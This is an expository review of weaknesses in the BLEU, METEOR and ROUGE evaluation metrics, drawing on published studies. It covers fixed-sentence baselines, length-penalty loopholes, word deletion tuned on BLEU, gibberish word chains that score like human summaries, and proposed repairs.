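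The penalty also made little difference to METEOR's agreement with human judges. Banerjee and Lavie tested the metric on seven Chinese–English systems from 2003. Adding the penalty to F_mean raised the correlation with the human scores from 0.952 to 0.964, compared with 0.941 for word recall alone and 0.817 for BLEU. For single sentences, the penalty raised the average correlation from 0.327 to 0.331. Matching stems and synonyms as well as identical words raised it more, from 0.293 to 0.331. But none of those systems was designed to exploit word order, so the test provides little evidence of how well the penalty protects against one that is.

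### One sentence for every input

A system can earn a respectable BLEU score without using its input. For each of several captioning and dialogue collections, Caglayan and colleagues searched the training data for the sentence that would score highest if a system returned it for every test item. The table compares each sentence's score with that of the strongest system they list for the same collection. The English translations of the Chinese and Japanese sentences are theirs.

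| Test set | Sentence returned for every input | Its BLEU | Strongest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD, video captions | A man is playing | 30.6 | 47.9 |
| VATEX, Chinese video captions | In a room, a man in black is dancing | 21.7 | 32.6 |
| STAIR, Japanese image captions | A person who is skiing stands | 16.3 | 38.5 |
| VATEX, English video captions | A man is working out in front of a group of people | 14.0 | 39.1 |
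| Flickr30k, image captions | A man in a blue shirt standing in front of a building | 12.2 | 27.1 |
| COCO, image captions | A pizza is sitting on top of a table | 9.1 | 34.4 |
| DailyDialog, conversation | Where do you want to go? | 3.8 | 6.2 |

"A man is playing" scores so well partly because MSVD has up to 41 captions for each video clip. The fixed sentence is almost never a complete caption, but it only needs to match part of one, such as "a man is playing a guitar". BLEU would normally penalize such a short output, but it uses the reference closest in length, and with so many captions, one is likely to be short. More references make BLEU fairer to unusual wording, but here they also make it easier for an uninformative sentence to score well.

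The fixed sentence also scored well on the other overlap metrics, except CIDEr-D, a version of CIDEr. On MSVD, the sentence got a METEOR score of 23.4, close to the 24.3 of a strong captioning system from 2015. Its CIDEr-D score was 0.15, compared with 0.78 for the best system.

Caglayan and colleagues chose each sentence by its score on the test set itself, which a developer could not normally do, so these figures are upper limits for the trick. In every row, the strongest system still had a higher BLEU score than the chosen sentence. But the Japanese sentence scored higher than a real system that captioned pictures in English and machine-translated the captions, which got 12.7. On MSVD, a program could get almost two-thirds of the best system's score without processing any video, so a score of 30 on that test set is not evidence that a system can recognise anything.

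Real systems can benefit from bland wording without going that far. When Caglayan and colleagues scored each set of human COCO captions against the other four, the human captions averaged 19.5 BLEU. A captioning model, also scored against four references, averaged 30.3. People describe a picture in many ways, so a model that always picks the most common phrasing is more likely to match one of the references. Caglayan and colleagues collected no human ratings, so they can't rule out that the model's captions were better, but that seems unlikely to explain an 11-point gap.

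### What happened with real systems

In NIST's 2005 Arabic–English evaluation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth out of seven by BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues compare its translation of one sentence with that of the system ranked second by BLEU. In the reference translation, Iran's foreign minister would "boycott" a conference. The judges' favourite used "will not attend", and the two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. The other translation left out the boycott and got 3 and 2, but it had more words that matched the reference, 27 against 24, and the same number of matching three-word runs.

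English speakers who knew no Arabic produced the judges' favourite entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six entries were all phrase-based statistical systems, which translate short phrases and reassemble them, and most of their developers had tuned them to maximise BLEU. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy scores among those six, but 14% when the seventh was included. Callison-Burch was not a neutral observer, because he had written the system description for the judges' favourite.

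Callison-Burch and colleagues found a similar bias in their own experiment. They compared Systran, a commercial program based on hand-written rules, with a statistical French–English system they had weakened by training it on 1/64 of the available data. The weakened system had a slightly higher BLEU score, but three judges who rated 300 sentences from each system preferred Systran.

In both cases BLEU underrated good text, so a system that imitates the references' phrasing can outscore a better system that doesn't.

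BLEU's defenders can reply that Papineni and colleagues designed it for a narrower purpose, which was to let developers test daily changes to a system and quickly discard bad ideas. Two versions of one system usually share the same wording habits, so BLEU's bias affects both about equally. Callison-Burch and colleagues agree that BLEU is suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system and for comparing systems of similar design, and their 87% figure supports this.

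Later evidence supports the defence only in part. *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter accepted BLEU for checks during development because most of the correlations for whole translation systems were above 0.70. But these correlations varied widely between contests. At the yearly WMT contest, the correlation for German into English was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013, and for English into German it was −0.43 in 2009. A developer therefore can't know in advance how closely BLEU will match human evaluations. Reiter could not test whether BLEU works better among similar systems, because many papers didn't describe how the systems worked.

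A 2015 contest entry is harder to reconcile with the defence, because BLEU failed there when comparing two systems of the same type. The task, at the Workshop on Asian Translation, was to translate Korean patents into Japanese. Tan, Dehdari and van Genabith describe their entry in *An Awkward Disparity between BLEU / RIBES Scores and Human Judgements*. It was a phrase-based system, like the organisers' baseline, and scored 85.23 BLEU against the baseline's 69.22.

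For each sentence, five crowd workers compared the entry's translation with the baseline's, and the majority decided which was better. The human score is 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons, so a system as good as the baseline gets about zero. The entry got −17.75. When the team rebuilt the baseline as a check, their copy scored 70.23 BLEU and +3.50 with the workers. An online translation service in the same contest scored only 55.05 BLEU but +38.75 with the workers, the highest human score of all.

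Tan and colleagues blame part of the mismatch on small differences in wording. In one sentence, the entry and the baseline differed only in how they wrote *sorezore*, "each". The entry, like the reference, used the characters usual in patents and scored 64.03. The baseline used the everyday spelling and scored 43.29, but the workers preferred it. In another sentence, the entry swapped a chemical's melting and crystallisation temperatures, a serious error in a patent, and all five workers chose the baseline. The entry scored only 5.5 BLEU points lower, about a quarter of the gap from the spelling of "each".

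Tan and colleagues suggest that the high score may have come from training on longer sentences and adding a second set of patent texts to the language model. The extra text probably helped the system imitate the collection's wording, but they don't report testing the two changes separately. The crowd workers also weren't experts, and some may simply have disliked patent style.

The workshop's organisers found the case odd enough to ask two translation experts to rate the entry as well. The experts gave it an average of 4.32 out of 5 for how much of the important information it conveyed, which is good by most standards. But the contest's three best entries got between 4.53 and 4.78, even though their BLEU scores were 14 to 30 points lower.

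## How can a system exploit the length penalty, and what closes the gap?

BLEU's brevity penalty compares the total length of the output with the total length of the references, so a system can cut one sentence short and make up the length in another. If a test set has two sentences, each with a 10-word reference, a system can write 14 words for the first and 6 for the second without penalty, because both totals are 20.

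A system gains most by moving words from hard sentences to easy ones. The scores in the table are word precision alone, multiplied by the brevity penalty. They assume that one of the four words cut from the hard sentence was a match and that two of the four words added to the easy sentence are matches.

| | 10 words each | 14 and 6 words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, scored alone | 6/10 = 0.60 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
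| Hard sentence, scored alone | 3/10 = 0.30 | 2/6 × 0.51 = 0.17 |
| Both, scored together | 9/20 = 0.45 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

Each sentence scores worse under BLEU on its own, but the total score improves. This works whenever a word added to the easy sentence is more likely to match the reference than the word cut from the hard one.

Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues (2008) point out in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* that a sentence's length can exceed 100% of its reference length, while real recall cannot exceed 100%. Here the first sentence's 140% offsets the second's 60%.

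### Three cases from practice

Chiang and colleagues ran into this problem three times in their own work. Each time, they were comparing versions of the same statistical system, the use of BLEU that its defenders consider safe.

One case involved the sign test, which checks whether the difference between two systems could be due to chance. The test replaces one sentence in system A's output with system B's version and records whether BLEU rises or falls. It then restores A's sentence and moves on to the next. If significantly more replacements raise the score than lower it, B counts as better.

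Every replacement can use the same spare words. If A's output is half a word too long per sentence over 1,000 sentences, it has about 500 spare words, so B's version of any one sentence could be far too short without triggering the penalty. Chiang and colleagues had two versions of a system with BLEU scores of 29.6 and 29.3. The first version's output had 2% more words than the references, and the second's had 3% fewer. By the sign test, each version was significantly better than the other. In *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) still applied the test to BLEU scores of systems whose outputs differed in length.

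In another case, the researchers tuned one Arabic–English system on newswire, one on weblogs and one on a mixture. They then translated a mixed test set twice, once with the matching system for each document and once with the system tuned on the mixture for every document. The length ratio in the table is output length divided by reference length.

| Test set | Mixed system: BLEU (length ratio) | Genre-specific systems: BLEU (length ratio) | Change in BLEU |
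|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 47.9 (1.14) | 51.1 (0.98) | +3.2 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 (0.87) | 16.8 (0.95) | +0.5 |
| Both | 31.5 (0.97) | 30.4 (0.96) | −1.1 |

The genre-specific systems scored higher than the mixed system on newswire and on weblogs separately, but lower on the two combined. A team that relied on the combined score would therefore have rejected the better system for each genre. The two approaches produced almost the same total length, but the mixed system wrote too much for newswire, where its words often matched the reference, and too little for weblogs, where they rarely did. This was not by design. The mixed system wrote about 1.35 English words per Arabic word in both genres, and the weblog references happened to be wordier than the newswire ones.

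In the most extreme case, Chiang and colleagues gave a Chinese–English system rules that translate a word into nothing, and set how often it used them by tuning on BLEU. The system deleted 7.7% of the words in the test set, and its BLEU score rose from 39.3 to 40.1, a significant gain.

Some of those deletions were reasonable, since certain Chinese particles have no English counterpart, but others were not. For "urban construction becomes new hotspot for foreign investment in qinghai", the system without deletion rules lost only a preposition and a verb ending. The system with deletion rules wrote "become new foreign investment hotspot", which omits both the subject and the place.

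To separate good deletions from bad ones, the team built a version that could delete only whole sentences. Dropping a whole sentence cannot make the rest more fluent, because the system translates each sentence independently. This version deleted 8.6% of the test words, and its BLEU score of 39.1 was not significantly below the original 39.3. An empty line adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of BLEU's pooled precision, so only the brevity penalty can lower the score for the missing text. The researchers collected no human ratings, but a translation missing almost a tenth of its text is clearly worse. They concluded that part of the gain from deleting single words was probably an artefact of BLEU too.

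### The strict brevity penalty

Chiang and colleagues proposed a small repair, which caps the length credit for each sentence at the length of its reference:

$$BP_{strict} = \exp\left(1-\frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i \min(c_i,\, r_i)}\right)$$

where c_i is the length of candidate i and r_i the length of its reference. The rest of BLEU stays the same. In the two-sentence example, the 14-word output now counts as 10 words and the 6-word output as 6, which gives 16/20 and a factor of exp(−0.25) = 0.78. The score for the uneven lengths falls from 0.50 to 0.39, below the 0.45 for two outputs of the right length, so the trade no longer pays.

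The two systems for which the sign test had given a misleading result did not differ significantly under the strict version. After the team retuned the newswire, weblog and mixed systems on the strict score, the genre-specific systems beat the mixed one by 0.3 points on newswire, 0.4 on weblogs and 0.2 overall.

The effect on deletion was larger. The table shows scores on the test set, with the share of words deleted in brackets.

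| System | Tuned on BLEU: BLEU | Same output: strict score | Retuned on the strict score: strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 39.3 (0%) | 36.9 | 37.1 (0%) |
| May delete words | 40.1 (7.7%) | 37.1 | 37.3 (5.0%) |
| May delete whole sentences | 39.1 (8.6%) | 34.5 | 37.5 (0%) |

The strict penalty cut the benefit of deleting words to an insignificant 0.2 points and lowered the score of the system that deleted sentences by more than two points. When that system was re-optimised for the new score, it almost stopped deleting sentences. This is better evidence than rescoring old output, because the optimiser could have found a way around the new penalty but did not. However, the optimiser was weak by today's standards, since it could only adjust the weights of a fixed set of components.

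The strict penalty also lowered the score of the system that deleted nothing by 2.4 points, because good translations naturally vary in length and those that run long no longer make up for those that run short. This matters little when comparing systems, as long as it affects them about equally. Like the original, the strict penalty adds no penalty for extra words, whereas the captioning metric CIDEr-D penalizes a length difference in either direction.

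The strict version agreed slightly better with human judges than BLEU did, with an average rank correlation of 0.72 against 0.67 on translations into English from the 2007 WMT contest. Chiang and colleagues distrusted such figures because a variant of another metric, set to give credit for every superfluous word, reached 0.79. None of the contest systems padded its output, so the flaw could not show up in the correlation. The researchers suggested adding to such data sets a few "straw-man systems" that produce very short or very long translations.

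### How other metrics scored the same outputs

The team also scored these outputs with the metrics METEOR, GTM (which combines precision and recall) and MaxSim (which finds the best pairing of similar items in the two texts). In the sign test, the first system consistently scored better on all three.

In the genre experiment, none of the three metrics gave an overall result that contradicted its results on both newswire and weblogs. METEOR, for instance, changed by −2.2 on newswire, +0.8 on weblogs and −0.7 overall. But all three preferred the mixed system on newswire, where its output was 14% too long. They may have done so because recall rewards extra words, rather than because the translation was better.

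Both systems that deleted text scored lower on METEOR and MaxSim. METEOR fell from 59.2 without deletion to 57.9 with word deletion and 57.2 with sentence deletion. GTM instead rewarded deletion, rising from 41.0 to 41.9 and 41.3, although the team did not test these differences for significance.

All of the systems had adapted to BLEU and none to METEOR, so the comparison provides little evidence of how METEOR would hold up under tuning. METEOR has its own loophole, because its emphasis on recall encourages output that is too long rather than too short. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, note earlier reports of "pathological verbosity" in systems tuned on METEOR.

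### Decomposability

Chiang and colleagues trace the BLEU failures mainly to a missing property that they call decomposability. A metric is decomposable at the sentence level if improving any sentence raises the total score and making any sentence worse lowers it. A weighted average of sentence scores has this property,

$$S = \sum_i w_i\, s_i$$

as long as the weights w_i are positive and do not depend on the system. Raising the score s_i of one sentence by some amount then raises the total by w_i times that amount, whatever happens elsewhere. A system that wins on both halves of a test set must win on the whole.

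Pooled precision looks like such an average but isn't one. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, write it out for a simplified BLEU, where m_i is the number of matches in sentence i and h_i the number of words the system wrote:

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i h_i} = \sum_i \left(\frac{h_i}{\sum_j h_j}\right)\frac{m_i}{h_i}$$

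The weight in brackets is the sentence's share of the system's own output. By writing 14 words instead of 10 for the easy sentence, the system raises that sentence's weight from 50% to 70%, so it can in effect choose which sentences count most. The strict brevity penalty lowers the score for doing this but does not change the pooled precision, which is why Chiang and colleagues say only that it reduces the problem.

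Pooling is harmless if the denominator comes from the references, because the system cannot change those. Word error rate, the speech-recognition measure that BLEU's inventors drew on, meets this condition. Chiang and colleagues combined it with BLEU's matching of multi-word runs in a metric called the 4-gram recognition rate. The metric lines up the candidate and reference in order, counts matching runs of one to four words, subtracts one for each inserted word, and divides by the total number of runs of those lengths in the reference. An empty line scores zero out of a fixed maximum. On the deletion outputs, the score fell from 18.7 to 17.1 for the system that deleted sentences, but only to 18.6 for the one that deleted words. The team did not tune a system on this metric.

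A simpler option is to compute BLEU for each sentence and take the plain average. Cavalin and colleagues found only one paper among 345 that did this. They argue that more researchers should, because in their tests averaged BLEU correlated at 0.78 with expert human scores, compared with 0.43 for ordinary pooled BLEU.

That gap is probably too large to be real. As a check, they also computed pooled BLEU on 1,000 random resamples of each test set and averaged the results. This should give nearly the same score as pooling the original set once, yet its correlation with the experts was 0.76. Their ordinary pooled scores also behaved like the score of a single sentence, however large the test set was. They attribute this to a weakness of pooling, but an error in computing the pooled scores is more likely. The algebra supports averaging better than these correlations do.

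### Why smoothed sentence scores favour short output

Averaging needs a usable BLEU score for every sentence, and so do many tuning methods. A common form of smoothing, known as BLEU+1, avoids zeros by adding one to both counts in each precision:

$$p_n = \frac{m_n + 1}{h_n + 1}$$

Here m_n is the number of matching n-word runs, and h_n is the total number of n-word runs in the candidate. In *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) found that this creates a length problem in the other direction.

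BLEU+1 computes precision as if the candidate and reference shared one additional n-gram of each length. To be consistent, it should also treat the reference as one word longer and compute the brevity penalty as exp(1 − (r + 1)/c). It still uses the original reference length r, which gives exp(1 − r/c). The precision rises but the penalty does not change, so BLEU+1 penalizes short candidates too little.

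The table shows how much removing or adding an unmatched word at the end of a 10-word candidate changes its score against a 10-word reference. The percentages are the same however many runs match.

| Change to the candidate | BLEU+1 | BLEU+1 with the penalty smoothed too |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an unmatched last word | +0.2% | −0.9% |
| Add an unmatched word at the end | −9.6% | −0.1% |

Under BLEU+1, a candidate one word short scores slightly better and a candidate one word long scores much worse, so a system that is unsure of a word can gain by leaving it out. Smoothing the length penalty as well as the n-gram counts removes most of this imbalance.

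Scoring one sentence at a time adds to the bias. In ordinary BLEU, a long sentence can raise the score by offsetting a short one elsewhere. A sentence scored alone gets no such benefit, so each one stays slightly shorter than its reference, and the small shortfalls add up.

Nakov and colleagues studied this in PRO, a tuning method that compares pairs of candidate translations and adjusts the system to rank the one with the higher BLEU+1 score first. They tested Arabic–English systems on two collections: news and other text from NIST, with four references per sentence, and TED talks from the IWSLT contest, with one reference per sentence. For the talks, they also swapped the tuning and test sets. PRO's output on the tuning sets was 2% to 5% too short. The output of MERT, an older method that tunes on corpus-level BLEU, was within half a percent of the right length.

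They then tried several fixes. Each cell shows the length ratio on the tuning set, followed by the change in BLEU on the test set.

| Repair | NIST | Talks | Talks, sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Smooth the brevity penalty too | 0.988, +0.20 | 0.987, +0.04 | 0.991, +0.65 |
| Also subtract the score of a candidate with no matches | 0.992, +0.34 | 0.996, −0.01 | 1.003, +0.62 |
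| Rescale reference lengths after each round | 0.984, +0.05 | 0.975, +0.05 | 0.972, +0.30 |
| Let the penalty exceed 1 for long output | 0.992, +0.36 | 1.024, −0.71 | 1.033, −0.05 |
| Rescale, and let the penalty exceed 1 | 0.993, +0.37 | 1.030, −0.92 | 1.037, −0.36 |
| Score each sentence within a larger pool | 1.000, +0.14 | 1.000, −0.14 | 1.000, +0.29 |

Smoothing the penalty gave the largest gain on the talks, 0.65 points, and combining two other repairs gave the largest gain on NIST, 0.37 points. On the talks, that combination made the output too long and lowered the scores. Nakov and colleagues advised developers to try several repairs and keep the one whose output length is closest to the references on the tuning set.

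To test whether PRO itself caused the short output, they used BLEU+1 in MIRA, a tuning method that normally uses an approximation of corpus-level BLEU and gets the length about right. MIRA's output was then also 1% to 3% too short. BLEU+1 therefore caused most of the problem, though PRO's larger shortfall on the talks suggests that its way of choosing pairs contributed.

The gains are in BLEU, not in human ratings. They show that the repaired score approximates corpus-level BLEU more closely, but they are evidence of better translations only if BLEU rewards the right length.

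He and Deng (2012), in *Maximum Expected BLEU Training of Phrase and Lexicon Translation Models*, adopted the repair that lets the penalty exceed 1. They wanted their sentence scores to imitate corpus-level BLEU, where a sentence's own length factor can effectively exceed 1. Chiang and colleagues had tried to abolish this same surplus with the strict brevity penalty. Developers need to keep BLEU's flaws in the training score if they want the highest BLEU score, but remove them if they want a score that is hard to exploit.

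Adding one to the n-gram counts matters most when the counts are small, so the bias is worst for short sentences. In 2013, Nakov and colleagues tried to avoid it by tuning only on the longer half of the sentences. PRO's translations then became too long, and many of the bad examples in its training pairs were soon "monsters", incoherent candidates that averaged around 250 words when the references averaged 53. Test BLEU was about three points below MERT's, and the fix the group had proposed in 2012 recovered only about one point. Excluding pairs whose candidates differed in length by more than 10 words solved the problem. MERT and MIRA never produced monsters, even when MIRA used BLEU+1, so the failure comes from PRO rather than the metric.

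Neural systems can pick up the same length biases when a metric selects their output. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) used various metrics to select from 100 candidate translations per sentence. For German–French, the references averaged 20.2 tokens. The translations selected averaged 19.6 tokens with smoothed BLEU, 20.4 with METEOR, 20.9 with a version of chrF that favours recall, and 18.0 with a version that favours precision.

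Ordinary decoding also gave 19.6, so the metric was not the only cause. But with the same selection method, one system's texts differed in length by 16% depending on the metric. Müller and Sennrich tried to cancel the bias by comparing each pair of candidates in both directions and combining the two scores, but the output was still shorter than the references.

### Several references of different lengths

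All of this assumes one reference length per sentence. When a sentence has several references, BLEU needs a rule for choosing an "effective" length. Chiang and colleagues compare three rules: the closest reference, as in the original BLEU; the shortest, as in NIST's early scoring tool; and the average. The table applies each rule to a sentence with references of 12 and 17 words and shows how many words the candidate is over or under the effective length.

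| Rule | 12-word candidate | 14-word candidate | 15-word candidate | 17-word candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Shortest | 0 | +2 | +3 | +5 |
| Average (14.5) | −2.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +2.5 |

Under the closest-reference rule, cutting a word can remove the penalty. If the references have 12 and 17 words, a 15-word candidate is closer to the longer one and counts as two words short. Cutting one word makes it closer to the 12-word reference, so it counts as two words too long, and this surplus can offset a shortfall in another sentence. The strict penalty would prevent the offset, but cutting the word would still remove the candidate's own penalty.

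The shortest-reference rule never rewards a cut in this way, but it is the most lenient rule. Copying the 17-word reference leaves five spare words, and adding references can make the rule more lenient but never stricter. Chiang and colleagues used this rule throughout because it was the most common at the time, so their three cases show BLEU under the rule that penalizes short output least.

Averaging the reference lengths avoids both problems, but a perfect copy of the 12-word reference then counts as 2.5 words short. Scored alone, that copy would lose 19% of its score.

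A later version of NIST's script, *mteval v13a*, uses the reference closest in length by default, takes the shorter one in a tie, and keeps the shortest-reference rule as an option. Guzmán and colleagues found that using several references with the closest-length rule made the length of tuned output more stable, since a somewhat long or short candidate often has a reference near its length. With a single reference, as in much recent work, the three rules give the same result, but a system can still move words from hard sentences to easy ones.

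## Can an unreadable text earn a high ROUGE score?

An unreadable text can earn a high ROUGE score, at least under ROUGE-1 recall, the version that early summarisation contests relied on. In 2007 Jonas Sjöbergh wrote a program that chains common words into gibberish, and its output scored about as well as summaries written by people.

ROUGE began as a recall score, so its length problem is the opposite of BLEU's: recall never falls when a system writes more.

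### How ROUGE works

ROUGE-N counts the runs of n words that a summary shares with a reference. With c for the candidate, r for the reference and g for each distinct n-gram, its recall and precision are

$$R_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count}_c(g),\, \text{count}_r(g)\big)}{\sum_g \text{count}_r(g)}, \qquad P_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count}_c(g),\, \text{count}_r(g)\big)}{\sum_g \text{count}_c(g)}$$

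The minimum is the same clipping that BLEU uses.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

$$R_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(c, r)}{|r|}, \qquad P_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(c, r)}{|c|}$$

where |c| and |r| are the lengths in words. Either kind of ROUGE can also combine precision and recall in a balanced F-score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either of them is low.

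The table scores three candidates against the reference "The committee approved the budget late on Friday".

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 precision | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 recall | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Friday the committee approved the budget | 7/8 | 7/7 | 0.93 | 5/7 | 5/8 |
| Budget Friday committee the vote approved on the late council | 8/8 | 8/10 | 0.89 | 0/7 | 4/8 |
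| The committee | 2/8 | 2/2 | 0.40 | 1/7 | 2/8 |

The jumble has the highest ROUGE-1 recall because it contains every word of the reference, and the wrong guesses "vote" and "council" don't lower recall. Wrong guesses do lower precision, but "The committee" gets a perfect precision score even though it leaves out the decision. ROUGE-2 separates the good sentence from the jumble most clearly. ROUGE-L barely separates them because the good sentence moves the day to the front, which lowers its score.

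The obvious way to stop a system from padding its summaries is to limit their length, as the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of summarisation contests run by NIST, did. In *A Brief Introduction of the ROUGE Summary Evaluation Package*, the notes to his software, Lin (2005) explains that earlier versions of ROUGE reported only recall because the contest rules already fixed the length.

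A length limit stops endless padding, but every word still uses up space, and only words that match a reference raise the score. The best strategy is then to fill the space with the words most likely to match, whether or not they form sentences.

### Sjöbergh's word chains

Sjöbergh (2007), in *Older Versions of the ROUGEeval Summarization Evaluation System Were Easier to Fool*, automated this strategy. His program counts the pairs of neighbouring words in the source text and links frequent pairs into a chain, so that each new pair starts with the word that ended the last one. It chooses greedily, taking the best-looking next word without planning ahead, and stops at the length limit of 665 bytes, roughly 100 English words.

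He tested the program on 114 documents, each with four human summaries.

| | Word chains | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 41.2% | 40.3% |
| Overall impression, three readers | 1.2 out of 5 | 4.9 out of 5 |

The human score comes from comparing the human summaries with one another. The two kinds of text score only 0.9 points apart, too little to matter much, but readers put them at opposite ends of their scale. Even untrained readers can see the problem, so this is about as clear a case of gaming as the definition allows.

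Human summaries score only 40% against each other because each includes some details and phrasings that the others don't. ROUGE also averages over the references by default. Lin recommends this for summaries because different summaries of one text can be equally good. But averaging favours words that many summarisers would use over a coherent selection that only one would make, and frequent words in the source are a good guess at the words many would use.

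Sjöbergh's method can adapt to two options in Lin's software that might seem to make gaming harder. One removes stop words, common words such as "the" and "of", before counting. Sjöbergh's program can then leave them out and use the bytes for frequent content words. The other option, stemming, reduces words to their stems, so that "approved" matches "approves". The program can then count stems instead of exact words, and no longer needs to match the exact form a person would use.

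### What exposed the chains

The chains' ROUGE-1 precision was only 30.6%. Precision and recall have the same numerator, so the chains must have had about a third more words than the human summaries (41.2/30.6 = 1.35). Common words tend to be short, so more of them fit within a byte limit.

When researchers compare human summaries with one another, each serves as both candidate and reference, so their average precision should be close to their recall of 40.3%. On these figures, the chains' F1 would be about 35%, against roughly 40% for the human summaries. F1, which combines precision and recall, therefore correctly ranks the human summaries higher, but the gap is still small given that readers rated the chains' text 1.2 out of 5.

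Precision also helps only if the candidate and reference differ in length. If both have 100 words, precision and recall are equal. A word limit, which Lin's software also offers, would have removed the chains' extra words, but it would have made precision redundant.

The chains also scored worse on longer n-grams and ROUGE-L. Each pair of adjacent words in a chain comes from the source, but three or four words in a row rarely make a phrase a person would write. The chains also ignore the order of the original sentences, which shortens their longest common subsequence with the references.

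Even human summaries score only a few per cent on longer n-grams. A 100-word reference has 97 four-word sequences, so a score of 3% means about three matches, and one shared name or stock phrase can change the result. Longer n-grams also favour systems that copy sentences from the article over those that reword them.

*SummAE* (2019), a paper on summarizing very short stories, found that ROUGE-2 and the precision scores unfairly penalized human summaries, which reworded the text heavily. It therefore reported only ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L recall, and cut every summary to 20 words. Dropping ROUGE-2 and precision was fairer to paraphrases, but it removed two of the three checks that had caught Sjöbergh's chains.

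Using several ROUGE scores together is a better defence than using any one of them, since a text must then match the reference in words, phrases and word order. The defence is still incomplete, because a 2022 attack gamed ROUGE and the learned metric BERTScore at the same time, and a model trained on ROUGE can search far more widely for high-scoring text than a method that chains words greedily.

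### Why F1 replaced recall

Lin added precision and F-scores to the ROUGE software for summaries with no enforced length. These included the output of neural summarisers, which became common from about 2015, because the model itself determines where each summary ends.

Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) explained the change to F1 in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*. Length limits varied between collections, which made results hard to compare, while recall without a limit unfairly favoured long summaries. F1 could penalize excess length without a limit.

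Their own experiments show how scoring by recall affects even a respectable system. On headlines, their models wrote about eight words, close to the human average. The official score for the DUC data was recall over the first 75 bytes, so they stopped the model from ending its summaries and made it write exactly 30 words every time. The extra words couldn't lower the score, since the scorer ignored everything after byte 75 and recall doesn't penalize wrong words before it. This was a sensible way to score well under the rules, but a reader of headlines would have had no use for it.

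F1 then became the standard score. *Progress Ratio Embeddings* (2025), a paper on controlling the length of generated text, still used ROUGE F1 as its main measure of summary quality, while acknowledging that the score correlates weakly with human judgment.

### How length still affects F1

F1 does penalize length, but more weakly than one might expect. For single words it simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{|c| + |r|}$$

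where m is the number of matching words. One more word adds 1 to the denominator and, if it matches with probability p, an average of 2p to the numerator. So the word raises the score if

$$p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

If a summary has an F1 of 0.40, adding any word with more than a 20% chance of matching the reference raises its expected score. Adding a word raises expected precision only if that word is more likely to match than the average word already in the summary. F1 therefore keeps rising long after the added words have become less likely to match than the rest of the text, and the formula doesn't make the score peak at the length of the reference.

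Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, varied the output length of four summarization methods on CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles with human-written highlights. The methods were taking the opening sentences, taking random sentences, TextRank (which picks the sentences most similar to the rest) and a neural model. For all four, ROUGE F1 rose steeply with length and then fell gradually, and no method gained from going beyond 100 words. The reference summaries in this collection average only about 55 words, according to *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), a study of human evaluation.

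The effect is even larger for headlines. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (Schumann, Mou and colleagues, 2020) scored a baseline that copies the first n words of the source sentence. The human headlines averaged eight words, but the baseline scored highest at about 18 words, where its ROUGE-1 F1 was 4.2 points higher than at eight. Published systems for the task averaged 9 to 15 words per headline, so some of the differences between their scores were probably due to length.

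Conversely, a correct, readable answer can earn a low score when the reference is very short. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined research on detecting hallucinations, false statements by language models, in answers to factual questions. Researchers often label an answer correct if its ROUGE-L F1 against the reference is at least 0.3. If the reference is a single word and the answer contains it, F1 is 2/(|c| + 1), where |c| is the number of words in the answer, so any answer of six or more words falls below 0.3. With the reference "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would count as a hallucination.

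A detector can score well under ROUGE labels just by detecting long answers. In one test, a detector based on the model's uncertainty about its own words ranked wrong answers above right ones 85% of the time under ROUGE labels. With labels from a language-model judge, this fell to 58%, where 50% is chance. On 200 answers that people also checked, the judge's agreement with them was 0.72 and ROUGE's was 0.14, where 0 is chance. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers.

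### Dividing by a random summary

Sun and colleagues proposed a correction for length. They divide a system's F1 by the F1 of random summaries of the same average length:

$$\text{Normalised score} = \frac{F_1(\text{system})}{F_1(\text{random, same length})}$$

The random summaries consist of whole sentences drawn from the article without repetition, and the team averaged the scores of ten draws. A result of 1.35 means that the system scored 35% higher than sentences chosen at random. The team recalculated the scores of 16 systems, and the table shows six of them.

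| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random F1 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up neural model, transformer version | 53 | 0.410 | 0.266 | 1.541 |
| Neural sentence extraction, then compression | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |
| The same extraction without compression | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| First three sentences | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |
| TextRank, up to 50 words | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 |
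| TextRank, up to 70 words | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 |

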